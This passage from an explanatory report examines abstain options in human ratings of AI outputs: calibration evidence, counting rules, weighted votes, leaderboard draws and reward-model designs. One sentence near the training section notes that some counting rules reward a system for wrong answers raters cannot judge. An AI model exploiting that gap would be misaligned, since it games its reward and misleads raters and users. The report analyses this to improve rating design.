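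With an average accuracy of 0.6, the first formula gives 25. If 30% of raters have an accuracy of 0.8 and the rest abstain, the second gives about 9. If only 10% of raters are that accurate, it gives about 28, and the project would do better to count everyone's guess. An abstain option therefore helps when abilities vary widely and enough raters pass a strict cut-off. The less able raters must also be the ones who feel unsure. Ding and Zhou assume that confidence and ability are positively correlated, and they tested their results only on synthetic data.

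### How abstaining changes what an approval means

Abstention also changes how much people who read the ratings later can trust an approval. Suppose a well-calibrated rater's credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On a binary scale with a cut-off of 0.5, she approves everything above 0.5. The average credence in that range is 0.75, so 75% of her approvals are correct.

If she abstains between 0.3 and 0.7, she approves only from 0.7 up, and 85% of her approvals are correct. By symmetry, so are 85% of her disapprovals. Her coverage falls to 60%. Her approval is now stronger evidence, even though she knows no more than before, because she withholds it from outputs she is unsure about.

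Chow's rule gives this band if a wrong verdict of either kind has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.3. On the binary scale, a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, so the expected loss is 0.25 per item. On the three-way scale, the rater gives a verdict on 60% of items and 15% of those verdicts are wrong, which contributes 0.09 to the expected loss. She abstains on the other 40%, which adds 0.12, for a total of 0.21 per item.

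The saving can disappear if the designer underestimates the loss from an abstention. With the same band and a true loss of 0.4 per abstention, the total loss is back to 0.25. At 0.5 it is 0.29, so the project would have done better with only thumbs up and thumbs down.

A wider band produces more reliable verdicts, at a rising price. The following figures are for 100 outputs and the same rater.

| Abstains between | Coverage | Share of verdicts correct | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
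|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 75% | 75 | 25 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 80% | 80% | 64 | 16 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 60% | 85% | 51 | 9 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 40% | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 20% | 95% | 19 | 1 |

Moving from no abstention to the narrowest band gives up 11 correct verdicts to avoid 9 wrong ones. The last step in the table gives up 17 correct verdicts to avoid 3 wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, found the same pattern when they simulated people who could decline to answer memory questions. With evenly spread, calibrated credences, accuracy rose linearly with the cut-off, while the number of correct answers fell at an increasing rate.

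The table also gives a reason to use the binary scale. When the rater abstains between 0.3 and 0.7, she gives up 24 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, so she would have been right 60% of the time if forced to guess on those 40 outputs. A project with one rater per item may not want verdicts that weak, but they can still be useful in a majority vote, as with the eleven raters described earlier.

When the two errors have different costs, the option to abstain may improve the accuracy of disapprovals more than that of approvals. With the medical costs and evenly spread credences, a rater using the binary scale disapproves of 80% of replies, and only 60% of those disapprovals are correct. On the three-way scale, 75% of her disapprovals are correct, while the share of her approvals that are correct rises only from 90% to about 94%. Most of her abstentions replace disapprovals that she would have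 given to be safe. A developer who wants to know what a chatbot gets wrong would therefore gain more from the option than one who wants a list of safe replies.

All these gains depend on credences that differ from item to item. Suppose half of a set of outputs are acceptable and a rater gives every one a credence of 0.5. She is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing which outputs to abstain on. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) separates calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones. Poorly calibrated confidence scores mislead the people who read them, and scores with zero sensitivity carry no information. Sensitivity matters most for an abstain button, because a designer can move a misplaced cut-off but can't use doubts unrelated to mistakes.

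### Do people know when they are unsure?

Koriat and Goldsmith tested this with 71 students at the University of Haifa. The students answered 60 general-knowledge questions, either from memory or by choosing among five options. They first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and say how likely each answer was to be right. Then they took the same test again, but could skip questions. One group won a shekel for each correct answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one. The other group lost ten shekels for each wrong answer.

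When students had to answer every question from memory, they got about 47% right. When they could skip questions and faced the smaller penalty, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38% of all the questions correctly. With multiple choice, the share of given answers that were right rose from about 64% to 84%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell to 47%. Students therefore withheld many of their wrong answers, but also some correct ones.

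Under Chow's rule, the students should have answered when their chance of being right was above 0.5 if wins and losses were equal, and above 10/11, or about 0.91, if a loss was ten times a win. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students' actual cut-offs averaged 0.61 and 0.84. The students became stricter when the penalty was larger, but not by as much as they should have. Raters will probably also adjust too little if the instructions say only that false approvals are serious, which is another reason to state the cut-offs explicitly. Whether raters follow them may also depend on how the project pays them.

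The students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. When they answered from memory, their confidence had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the decision to answer but only 0.87 with being right (1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship). For multiple choice, the figures were 0.93 and 0.68.

In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith tested the effect of confidence being a poor guide to accuracy. They gave 30 students a mixture of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently give as Sydney. Each student again took the test twice, once required to answer every question and once allowed to skip.

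| Questions | Correct when forced to answer | Correct among answers given freely | Correct answers as a share of all questions, with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

The students used similar cut-offs for both sets, but being able to skip questions barely helped on the deceptive set. Four out of five answers they chose to give were still wrong, even though they lost money for each wrong answer. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith assembled another set that was just as hard but not misleading. On that set, accuracy rose from about 11% to 63% when students could skip, so the problem was that the deceptive questions were misleading, rather than difficulty alone.

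### Confidence in AI answers

Students searching their memories are an imperfect model for raters, who judge answers that someone else has written. The participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) were closer to the rater's position. They read a question and a language model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some of the questions came from a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which people without expertise do little better than chance. Most of the participants were laypeople, so they had to judge largely by how the explanation read.

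People tended to overestimate how often the model was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The size of the overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked them across a wide range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A participant who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have guessed too high for that reason alone. The study also used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all much weaker than current models, so the same level of trust might be less excessive today. Neither point explains the effect of length. For a lay rater, a long, fluent but false reply works like one of the deceptive questions, and she will often approve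 it without thinking of abstaining.

Steyvers and colleagues narrowed both gaps by rewording the explanations to express the model's own uncertainty. A rating project usually can't do this, because raters should see the reply that users will see. It could show the model's confidence beside the reply, but the rating would then no longer be independent of the model.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) finds that people have some sense of their own uncertainty. Participants answered yes-or-no questions and stated their confidence. They were right 66% of the time and only slightly overconfident, expecting to be right 70% of the time. They gave 50:50 odds for nearly 35% of their answers, which a rater with an abstain option could have set aside. But they were more overconfident when they felt certain. This pattern suits a three-way scale poorly, because raters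 abstain when they are in doubt and the verdicts they feel certain about remain.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured how well people's confidence separated their right test answers from their wrong ones. The score can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.75 for people who worked without AI, 0.70 for people with only an AI assistant, and 0.75 for people who also received feedback on their own judgement, and the differences were not statistically significant. These people also underestimated their test scores by half a question to one question on a six-point test. Overconfidence is therefore not universal, and some raters will abstain too often.

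*Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to rate the logic of arguments that contained fallacies and to say how confident they were in their ratings. Hasty generalisations often misled them, even though they were less confident about those ratings. The paper links this to Nahar and colleagues (2025), who found that people rated minor AI hallucinations as fairly accurate but with less confidence. If this reading is right, some raters notice that something is wrong and approve anyway, and an abstain button would let them record their doubt. The evidence on fallacies compares averages across types of argument, so it can't show that the same person was both unsure and wrong about a particular argument.

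Together, these results suggest that abstention will remove a fair share of ordinary mistakes but few of the mistakes caused by persuasive writing. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* warns that differences in metacognitive sensitivity can be a by-product of differences in ability at the task. Better raters may therefore seem to know their own limits better only because the task is easier for them, so a designer comparing how wisely raters abstain should compare raters of similar accuracy.

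### When a rater's confidence is wrong

An example shows how much the option to abstain can help a rater whose credences are inaccurate. It uses the earlier penalties of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0.3 for an abstention, so the cut-offs are 30% and 70%. The true chances that outputs are acceptable are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Anna's credences match those chances. Ben is overconfident, and his credences are twice as far from 50% as the true chances. He is 70% sure that an output is acceptable when the true chance is 60%, and completely sure when it is 75% or higher. Carla trusts AI too much and adds 20 percentage points to every chance, up to a maximum of 100%.

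| Rater | Coverage | Approvals that are correct | Expected cost, binary scale | Expected cost, three-way scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 85% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Carla | 60% | 75% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Ben abstains on 20% of the outputs when he should abstain on 40%. He is right to abstain on those 20%, so the option still reduces his loss. But he is as overconfident as before, and he is right only about 88% of the time when he feels certain.

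Carla is harder to detect because her coverage is the same as Anna's. A designer who looks only at how often people abstain would think both were using the scale well. But Carla abstains when the true chance is between 10% and 50%, although she should disapprove half of those outputs, and she approves everything above 50%. Her approvals are therefore no more reliable than Anna's would be on a binary scale.

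The three-way scale sorts judgements by how sure the rater feels, so it can't correct misplaced confidence. A designer who has measured the error can compensate by moving the cut-offs. If Carla approves only at a felt confidence of 0.9 and disapproves at 0.5 or below, her verdicts become identical to Anna's. For Ben, the right cut-offs are 0.9 and 0.1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that, for machine classifiers, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A rating project could likewise use stricter cut-offs for approval on subjects where its raters have proved too trusting. Neither remedy works on deceptive outputs, where confidence is almost unrelated to the truth.

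### A binary verdict plus a confidence rating

Instead of offering an abstain button, designers could ask separately whether the output is acceptable and how sure the rater is. The data would then distinguish an approval at 55% confidence from one at 95%, and the analyst could set the abstention band afterwards, change it if the cost of a pharmacist changes, or correct for a rater like Carla. A three-way scale fixes the band during rating, and an abstention doesn't show which way the rater was leaning. *Design and Evaluation of Crowd-sourcing Platforms Based on Users Confidence Judgments* (2022) adds that a project can use workers' confidence to weight their votes and to assess how well they judge themselves.

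Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment supports this objection. Students had to answer every question and rate their confidence, and later they could choose which questions to answer or skip. Applying one estimated cut-off per student to the confidence ratings matched 92% of these later decisions. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Koriat and Goldsmith chose each student's cut-off to fit the same decisions as closely as possible. Even so, someone who had only the confidence ratings could have reconstructed most of the abstentions.

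The main objection to asking for both a verdict and a confidence rating is the extra effort. If a confidence slider takes four seconds, 50,000 ratings require about 56 extra hours of work. The forced verdict may waste even more time. A rater who sees at once that judging a reply requires knowledge of cardiology could abstain and move on, but the two-question format makes her work towards a verdict that she will then mark as a guess. Tired raters may also leave the slider at the same value for every item, which makes the extra detail worthless.

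Asking raters how confident they are may also add little when they can already skip. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (Li and Varshney, 2017) studied workers who could skip simple yes-or-no tasks and who chose from a set of confidence levels when they answered. The answers were combined by weighted majority vote, with the weights chosen to get the best result. Surprisingly, the confidence reports did not improve the final classification, so Li and Varshney recommend offering the skip option without them. This result covers only the accuracy of the combined answer, and confidence reports may still have other uses, such as finding out that a group of raters is too trusting.

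Shah and Zhou also describe an interface that combines the two formats by letting workers answer as "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or choose "I'm not sure". They treat skipping as the lowest level of confidence, which makes the three-way scale a very coarse confidence scale.

A large project should probably collect detailed confidence ratings only at the start. Raters could give a verdict and a percentage confidence for each of a few hundred outputs that experts have already checked. If only 70% of the outputs they call acceptable with 90% confidence are in fact acceptable, the designer can set the confidence required for approval accordingly. Raters can then use the three buttons for the remaining work.

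## Counting approvals, abstentions and disapprovals

When several people's ratings of an output are combined into a score, the way abstentions are counted can determine which output scores highest. Suppose 100 people rate each of three chatbot replies.

| Reply | Approve | Abstain | Disapprove | Net approval | Approvals among verdicts | Approvals among all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 66.7% | 60% |
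| B | 35 | 60 | 5 | 30 | 87.5% | 35% |
| C | 66 | 0 | 34 | 32 | 66% | 66% |

The same answers can produce different rankings of replies A, B and C, depending on how the analyst counts them. C ranks first on net approval, and A and B tie for second. If the analyst drops the abstentions and takes approvals as a share of the remaining verdicts, the order is B, A, C. If she divides approvals by all 100 raters, the order is C, A, B.

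### Which question each rule answers

The share of approvals among all raters shows how many of the people asked were willing to vouch for the reply. This suits a medical chatbot that should send only replies that enough people have approved. It doesn't show whether the other raters disliked the reply or couldn't judge it, so B would still score 35% if all 60 abstainers had disapproved.

The share of approvals among verdicts shows how often the people who felt able to judge the reply found it acceptable. If B is about tax law and the 40 people who judged it were accountants, 87.5% is probably the most useful figure. But a reply with one approval and 99 abstentions would score 100%. A quorum, or minimum number of verdicts, prevents this, although raters who want a particular result can exploit it by withholding their verdicts.

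Net approval measures how far support exceeds opposition, but not the level of either. Alcantud and Laruelle point out that the rule is unaffected by pairing, the parliamentary practice in which two members on opposite sides agree not to vote. If each of A's 30 opponents paired off with a supporter, A would have 30 approvals, 70 abstentions and no disapprovals. Its net approval would still be 30, but its share of approvals among verdicts would rise from 67% to 100%.

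*Dilemma with approval and disapproval votes* examines how counting rules compare a candidate who receives only neutral votes with one who has both supporters and opponents. Ranking candidates first by fewest disapprovals favors the neutral candidate, while ranking them first by most approvals favors a contested one. Under net approval, the neutral candidate wins unless a rival has more supporters than opponents. A fourth rule keeps a candidate unless a rival does at least as well on both approvals and disapprovals and better on one.

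In the example, choosing the reply with the fewest disapprovals would select B, choosing the one with the most approvals would select C, and the fourth rule would keep all three. In an election, a neutral candidate may be a harmless compromise. But if all 100 raters abstained on a reply, nobody could judge it, and a project that looks only for the fewest disapprovals could release it.

### What the abstainers would have said

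The rules rank the replies differently because each implies a different assumption about how abstainers would have voted if forced. Dividing approvals by all raters counts no abstainers as approving. Dropping abstentions means assuming that abstainers would have split like the people who gave verdicts, so 52.5 of B's 60 abstainers would have approved. Net approval ranks replies the same way as adding half of the abstainers to the approvals. The next table shows how many approvals each reply would have under different assumptions.

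| Abstainers who would approve | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 66 | C, A, B |
| 50% | 65 | 65 | 66 | C, then A and B level |
| 60% | 66 | 71 | 66 | B, then A and C level |
| 70% | 67 | 77 | 66 | B, A, C |

B overtakes C if at least 32 of B's 60 abstainers would have approved. The designer can check this by asking the abstainers which way they lean. A small sample will reveal only a strong lean, since an even split could easily produce 12 approvals out of 20.

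### When abstentions cluster on hard items

Dropping abstentions does not bias the results if they occur at random. If raters abstain more often on hard items, where AI systems also tend to make more mistakes, dropping the abstentions makes a system look better than it is, as does dropping items that automatic judges could not assess. Dropping abstentions can even make the worse of two systems score higher.

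Suppose developers compare two versions of a chatbot on 50 easy and 50 hard questions, with one rater per reply. The raters judge every easy reply but abstain on 40 of the 50 hard ones. All their verdicts are correct, and the ten hard replies they judge are typical of the rest.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies to easy questions | 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Acceptable replies to hard questions | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
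| Acceptable replies overall | 70 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Approvals among verdicts | 50 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Net approval | 40 | 38 |

The new version is better by seven replies in a hundred, but it scores worse on approvals among verdicts, net approval, and approvals among all raters (49 to 50). Changing the counting rule can't fix this because the ratings contain too little information about hard questions.

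The analyst can correct the scores by calculating the approval rate separately for easy and hard questions, then weighting each rate by that group's share of all questions. For the new version, 84% of 50 plus 70% of 50 gives 77, or an approval rate of 77%. But this works only because the ten hard replies that raters judged were typical of the hard replies. If raters had judged only the hard replies that were obviously right, the correction would exaggerate the chatbot's quality. A safer method is to have experts check a random sample of the replies on which raters abstained.

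Bias can also arise within a single item if raters are more reluctant to disapprove than to approve. Suppose 50 of 100 raters would approve of a reply and 50 would disapprove, but 10 of the first group and 30 of the second abstain. The result is 40 approvals, 40 abstentions and 20 disapprovals. Two-thirds of the raters who did not abstain approved, although opinion is evenly divided.

Voting theorists face the same difficulty. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) notes that the theorem implicitly assumes that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote does not depend on which alternative the voter prefers. In the last example, the decision does depend on that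 preference.

### Abstaining compared with flipping a coin

If unsure raters have no idea whether an output is acceptable, scoring their abstentions as zero gives the same expected total as forcing them to guess. A rater who flips a coin adds +1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages to the 0 that an abstention always adds.

The coin flips do add noise. One flip has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of *k* flips has a standard deviation of √*k*. If B's 60 abstainers all flipped coins, B's net approval would still average 30, but with a standard deviation of about 7.7. B would beat C's score of 32 about 35% of the time and tie with it another 10%. With abstentions scored as zero, C always leads by 2.

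When a project switches from a binary scale to a three-way scale, net approval is better than the share of raters who approve for comparing results from before and after the switch. If B's unsure raters had been flipping coins on the binary scale, about 65 of 100 people would have approved of B. Only 35 approve once they can abstain, so the approval share would fall sharply even though neither the reply nor anyone's opinion had changed. Net approval would average 30 on both scales.

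The equivalence depends on unsure raters splitting evenly when forced to choose. If 60% of B's abstainers would have approved, scoring them as zero would understate B's net approval by 12 on average.

### When weak opinions add up

Abstention can make a majority vote more accurate. Suppose ten raters judge one output, four of them are right 90% of the time, and the other six are right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, and a coin flip settles ties. If all ten vote, the majority is right about 93.5% of the time. If the six weaker raters abstain, this rises to 97.2%. The main objection to abstention is that, in other cases, many weak opinions can be more accurate together than a few strong ones.

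When one rater is right 90% of the time and sixty others are each right 60% of the time, accuracy falls if the sixty abstain. A majority of all 61 is right about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong rater alone. In *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, Feld and Grofman make the general point that a group can be more accurate than its first member even when every added member is less competent.

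Adding weak voters to a strong one can make the majority less accurate unless there are many of them. *Are two better than one* studies what happens when a group with an odd number of members gains two more, which avoids ties. If two raters join one who is right 90% of the time, they change the result only when they both disagree with her. Adding them helps only if each is right more than 75% of the time. Two newcomers at 60% would reduce the group's accuracy from 90% to about 79%. It takes a little over 30 such newcomers before the majority is more accurate than the strong rater alone, and most rating projects collect far fewer votes per item.

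Counting weak opinions also helps only if they are right more often than wrong. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that as a group grows, its majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if its members' average chance of being right is above 50%, and zero if the average is below 50%. Lay raters can fall below 50% when a reply is fluent but false.

Real projects have both kinds of items, and the people running them often can't tell which is which. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used simulations and mathematical analysis in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* to show that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate when tasks vary in difficulty. For example, suppose raters are right 80% of the time on half of the items and 40% of the time on the other half, which are misleading. One rater is right on 60% of all items and a majority of five on 63%, but a majority of 101 is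 right on only about 51%, because it is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second.

In *Optimum committee size*, Karotkin and Paroush analyse a related trade-off between a team's size and its competence, which falls as the team grows. A rating project faces this trade-off when it has already recruited all the experts it can and must decide whether to add lay raters.

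### Weighting votes by their odds of being right

If a project knows how likely each vote is to be right, it can give weak opinions less weight than strong ones instead of ignoring them or counting them in full. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes the best rule, which Nitzan and Paroush established in 1982 for independent voters of known accuracy. A vote that is right with probability *r* gets the weight log(r/(1 − r)), its log-odds.

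A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, the natural logarithm of those odds. A rater who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41, so one vote from the first rater counts for about as much as 5.4 votes from raters like the second. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Scoring an abstention as zero is therefore correct for a rater who would have guessed at random, but it discards some information from one who would have been right 60% of the time.

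Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* gives an example of a group with two people who are 90% accurate and three who are 60% accurate. The table compares this group with the two earlier ones.

| Group | All votes count equally | Only the 90% raters vote | Votes weighted by log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 90%, six at 60% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| One at 90%, sixty at 60% | about 95% | 90% | about 97% |
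| Two at 90%, three at 60% | 87.7% | 90% | 92.7% |

Weighting gives the best result in all three groups. In the first group, the weaker raters decide the outcome only when the four stronger ones are split two against two. The weights can be approximate. Shapley and Grofman gave each strong voter three times the weight of a weak one instead of 5.4 times, and reached the same 92.7% accuracy because both sets of weights lead to the same decisions.

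Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option*, extended this rule to workers who may skip questions. They compared the probability of the observed answers if the truth were "yes" with their probability if it were "no". If a worker is equally likely to skip in both cases, the skip multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out. The best rule then adds up the log-odds of the workers who answered and ignores the rest.

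Abstentions are evidence against an output if they are more common on bad outputs. Suppose raters abstain on 10% of acceptable replies and 30% of unacceptable ones, perhaps because something in a bad reply bothers them but they can't say what. Each abstention then triples the odds that the reply is unacceptable, as would a disapproval from someone who is right 75% of the time. A project can check for this pattern by comparing abstention rates on outputs that experts have already judged good or bad.

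Log-odds weights depend on how accurate each rater is, which projects rarely know. They can estimate accuracy with gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed in with the rest, but short tests give unstable weights. A rater who gets ten out of ten has observed odds of 10 to 0, so her weight would be infinite and she could overrule everyone else. One simple remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record. Her odds then become 11 to 1 and her weight about 2.4.

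Li and colleagues weight each worker by μ⁻ⁿ, where μ is the crowd's average accuracy when it answers and n is the number of questions the worker answered, so they don't have to estimate each worker's accuracy. With an average accuracy of 0.8, a worker who answers all three questions in a set gets a weight of 1.95, and one who answers only one gets 1.25. They reason that honest people who answer more questions probably know more. But a worker who guesses at everything would also get the highest weight. When many workers do this, Li and colleagues consider discarding the responses of anyone who never skips, which would also discard the best experts' responses.

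Li and Varshney found that, with their weighting method, asking for confidence levels adds nothing to a skip option. Their method bases each worker's weight on how many questions the worker answers, and uses confidence levels only to estimate the crowd's average accuracy. That estimate is poor because rounding confidence to a few levels introduces errors. They acknowledge that log-odds weights would be best if each answer's chance of being right were known exactly. As the table suggests, a project could therefore still gain from asking about confidence if it has checked that its raters' "sure" answers are right 90% of the time and their "unsure" answers 60% of the time.

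### When an unsure option lowers the cost

With an ordinary majority vote, the value of abstention depends on how many strong raters there are and how strong they are. Ding and Zhou's formulas from the previous section show this for the two groups of raters above. For the group with four strong raters out of ten, the estimated number of raters needed is proportional to 5.2 if everyone answers and 3.9 if only the strong ones do. For the group with one strong rater in 61, the figures are 23 and 95. The second figure is higher because the project would pay for about 60 abstentions to get each strong vote.

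Ding and Zhou require raters' accuracy to vary widely and their confidence to track it. They also require the crowd's average accuracy to be above 50% and the confidence threshold to be above that average, and they assume that nobody's accuracy is more than 50 percentage points below the average. Their formula for the threshold is μ + ½√(1 − √(1 − 4σ²)), where μ is the average accuracy and σ² is the variance of accuracy across the crowd. The threshold rises with the variance because a more varied crowd contains more very good raters, so the project can be stricter.

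Confidence is an imperfect sign of ability, so Ding and Zhou add a short test before the real work. Each rater answers a few questions with known answers and continues only if they get them all right. The test is meant to remove some of the weakest raters, and Ding and Zhou found that even one question was useful.

In the simulations, raters' average accuracy was 52% and the variance ranged from 0.048 to 0.122, so the threshold was between about 0.68 and 0.79. The unsure option outperformed a simple majority in every case, and it reduced the number of raters needed most in the most varied crowd. However, an average of 52% favours the option because forced answers from such a crowd are barely better than coin flips. Abstentions lose much more useful information when raters average 75%.

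If the project's organisers don't know how their raters' abilities vary, Ding and Zhou suggest finding the threshold during the work. Their algorithm gives each new rater one of several thresholds, such as 0.6 or 0.8, and records whether the rater answers. A stricter threshold earns more credit per answer but produces fewer answers. Over time, the algorithm assigns the threshold with the best average credit more often, while occasionally trying the others. It never checks whether the answers are right, so raters who are confident and wrong would distort its choice of threshold.

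### Draws on AI leaderboards

Leaderboards for AI models provide large-scale evidence on how to count a middle answer, although theirs is a draw between two responses. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign of equal strength. In the Elo system, a model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If both models correctly answer "What is 7 times 8?" and the voter declares a draw, the higher-rated model loses points and the other gains them, even though the question was too easy to show which was better.

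Tang and colleagues tested whether leaderboards should count such draws. They used three datasets from Arena, with about 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of models that search the web and 30,000 of models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws. They ran four rating systems through each dataset in order, predicting every result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once with all updates and once without the updates for draws.

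Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved the systems' predictions, even though they still had to predict draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so the gain did not come simply from using less data. The gain was small in absolute terms, with Elo's accuracy on the web-search dataset rising from 43.9% to 45.0%.

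To look for the cause of the draws, Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 judge the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions in 3,000 comparisons. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models can give the same correct answer. Draws were about equally common whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart, though slightly less common among the most unequal pairs. The judgments of difficulty and subjectivity came from GPT-4.1 rather than the voters, but the result for the models' ratings doesn't depend on them.

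The findings about draws apply only indirectly to abstention, because a draw compares two outputs, and draws were most common on easy questions, while raters tend to abstain on hard ones. Models of ties, which are used to train reward models, therefore can't simply be applied to abstentions.

Tang and colleagues' method is easier to transfer than their result. A project could score its chatbots once with abstentions as zeros and once without them, then check which scores better predict expert verdicts on a new random sample of replies. Experts should judge every reply in that sample, including those on which ordinary raters would abstain, because leaving those replies out would favour dropping the abstentions.

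## Training a model on three-way ratings

Training adjusts an AI system to produce outputs that score higher, so the way abstentions are counted affects what the system learns to write as well as how existing outputs are scored. Under some counting rules, a system that can't find the right answer scores higher with a wrong answer that raters can't judge than with one they can easily reject.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

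Developers usually build a reward model by adding a layer to a language model so that it produces a single score for each response, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes. On a binary scale, the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) can turn the score s into a predicted probability of approval. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 1 means about 73%.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed ratings as probable as possible. A reply with a score of 1 has a predicted approval probability of 0.73. If a rater approves of it, training raises the score in proportion to the error, 0.27. If the rater disapproves, training lowers the score in proportion to 0.73. These adjustments balance when the predicted approval rate matches the real one.

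This formula has no term for an abstention. The developer can drop abstentions, or can score them as 0, between −1 and +1, and train the reward model to predict the score. With the usual squared-error loss, the model learns to predict the average score, which is net approval per rater. Scoring abstentions as 0 treats each one as evidence that the reply is halfway between good and bad. The developer can instead train the model to predict a separate probability for the middle answer, and the right way to do so depends on what that answer means.

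### When the middle answer means middling quality

If raters use the middle label for so-so replies, the three answers have a natural order, and an ordered logit is a suitable model. It places each reply on a single line of quality and divides the line at two cut-points, c₁ and c₂. A reply with score s has these probabilities:

- Disapprove: σ(c₁ − s)
- Middle: σ(c₂ − s) − σ(c₁ − s)
- Approve: σ(s − c₂)

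Suppose the cut-points are −1 and 1. A reply with a score of 0 gets 27% disapprovals, 46% middle ratings and 27% approvals. At a score of 2, the shares are 5%, 22% and 73%. Training estimates the cut-points along with the scores, and the cut-points will be further apart if raters use the middle label often. A middle rating is informative in this model because it pulls a very high or very low score towards the centre.

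### When the middle answer means "cannot tell"

A rater who can't judge a reply hasn't rated its quality, so the reward model needs two parts, one for the probability t that a rater gives a verdict and one for the quality score s. An abstention has probability 1 − t, an approval has probability tσ(s), and a disapproval has probability t(1 − σ(s)), where σ is the logistic function. Training on an abstention changes the estimate of t but not the quality score.

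*Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) presents a system of this kind for ordinary classification tasks. The system learns the labels and the labeller's abstention rate separately and assumes they are independent. A label updates both estimates, while an abstention updates only the estimate of the abstention rate.

The system also uses the estimated abstention rate to choose what to ask next, because abstentions use up part of the labelling budget. One of Nguyen and colleagues' selection rules gives the lowest priority to items on which the labeller is certain to abstain. When two labels seem equally likely, it gives the highest priority to items with an abstention rate of about one third, because the rule is designed to learn the abstention pattern as well as the labels.

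A two-part model that assumes abstention is independent of quality loses useful evidence when raters abstain more often on bad replies, because an abstention is then a sign that the reply is bad. The part that predicts quality is also trained only on replies that some rater felt able to judge, so its scores on obscure subjects are partly extrapolated from easier ones.

### What happens with the wrong model

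The two models can rank replies in opposite orders from the same ratings. The table compares a reply about inheritance tax with a reply about packing for a hike, again with cut-points of −1 and 1.

| Reply | Approve | Middle | Disapprove | Ordered-logit score | Approval rate in the two-part model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 27% | 70% | 3% | 0.52 | 90% |
| Packing | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.20 | 75% |

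If the middle answer means "so-so", the ordered logit correctly ranks the packing reply higher, because most raters thought it was good and 70% thought the tax reply was mediocre. The two-part model would ignore that 70% and reward the system for writing more replies like the tax reply.

If the middle answer means "I can't judge this", nine out of ten people who could judge the tax reply approved of it. The ordered logit would then give it too low a score because few raters understand inheritance tax. It would also give a bad technical reply too high a score, since abstentions pull low scores up towards the centre.

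A developer can check which model fits by looking at replies with equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. Suppose one reply gets 45% approvals, 10% middle answers and 45% disapprovals, and another gets 15%, 70% and 15%. The ordered logit gives both a score of 0 and predicts the same share of middle answers for each. If differences like this are common, something other than quality is affecting the middle answers, probably how hard the replies are to judge. Where raters have also given their reasons, the developer can combine the two models, using one part to predict whether the rater could judge the reply and an ordered logit to predict the verdict.

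### Learning from ties

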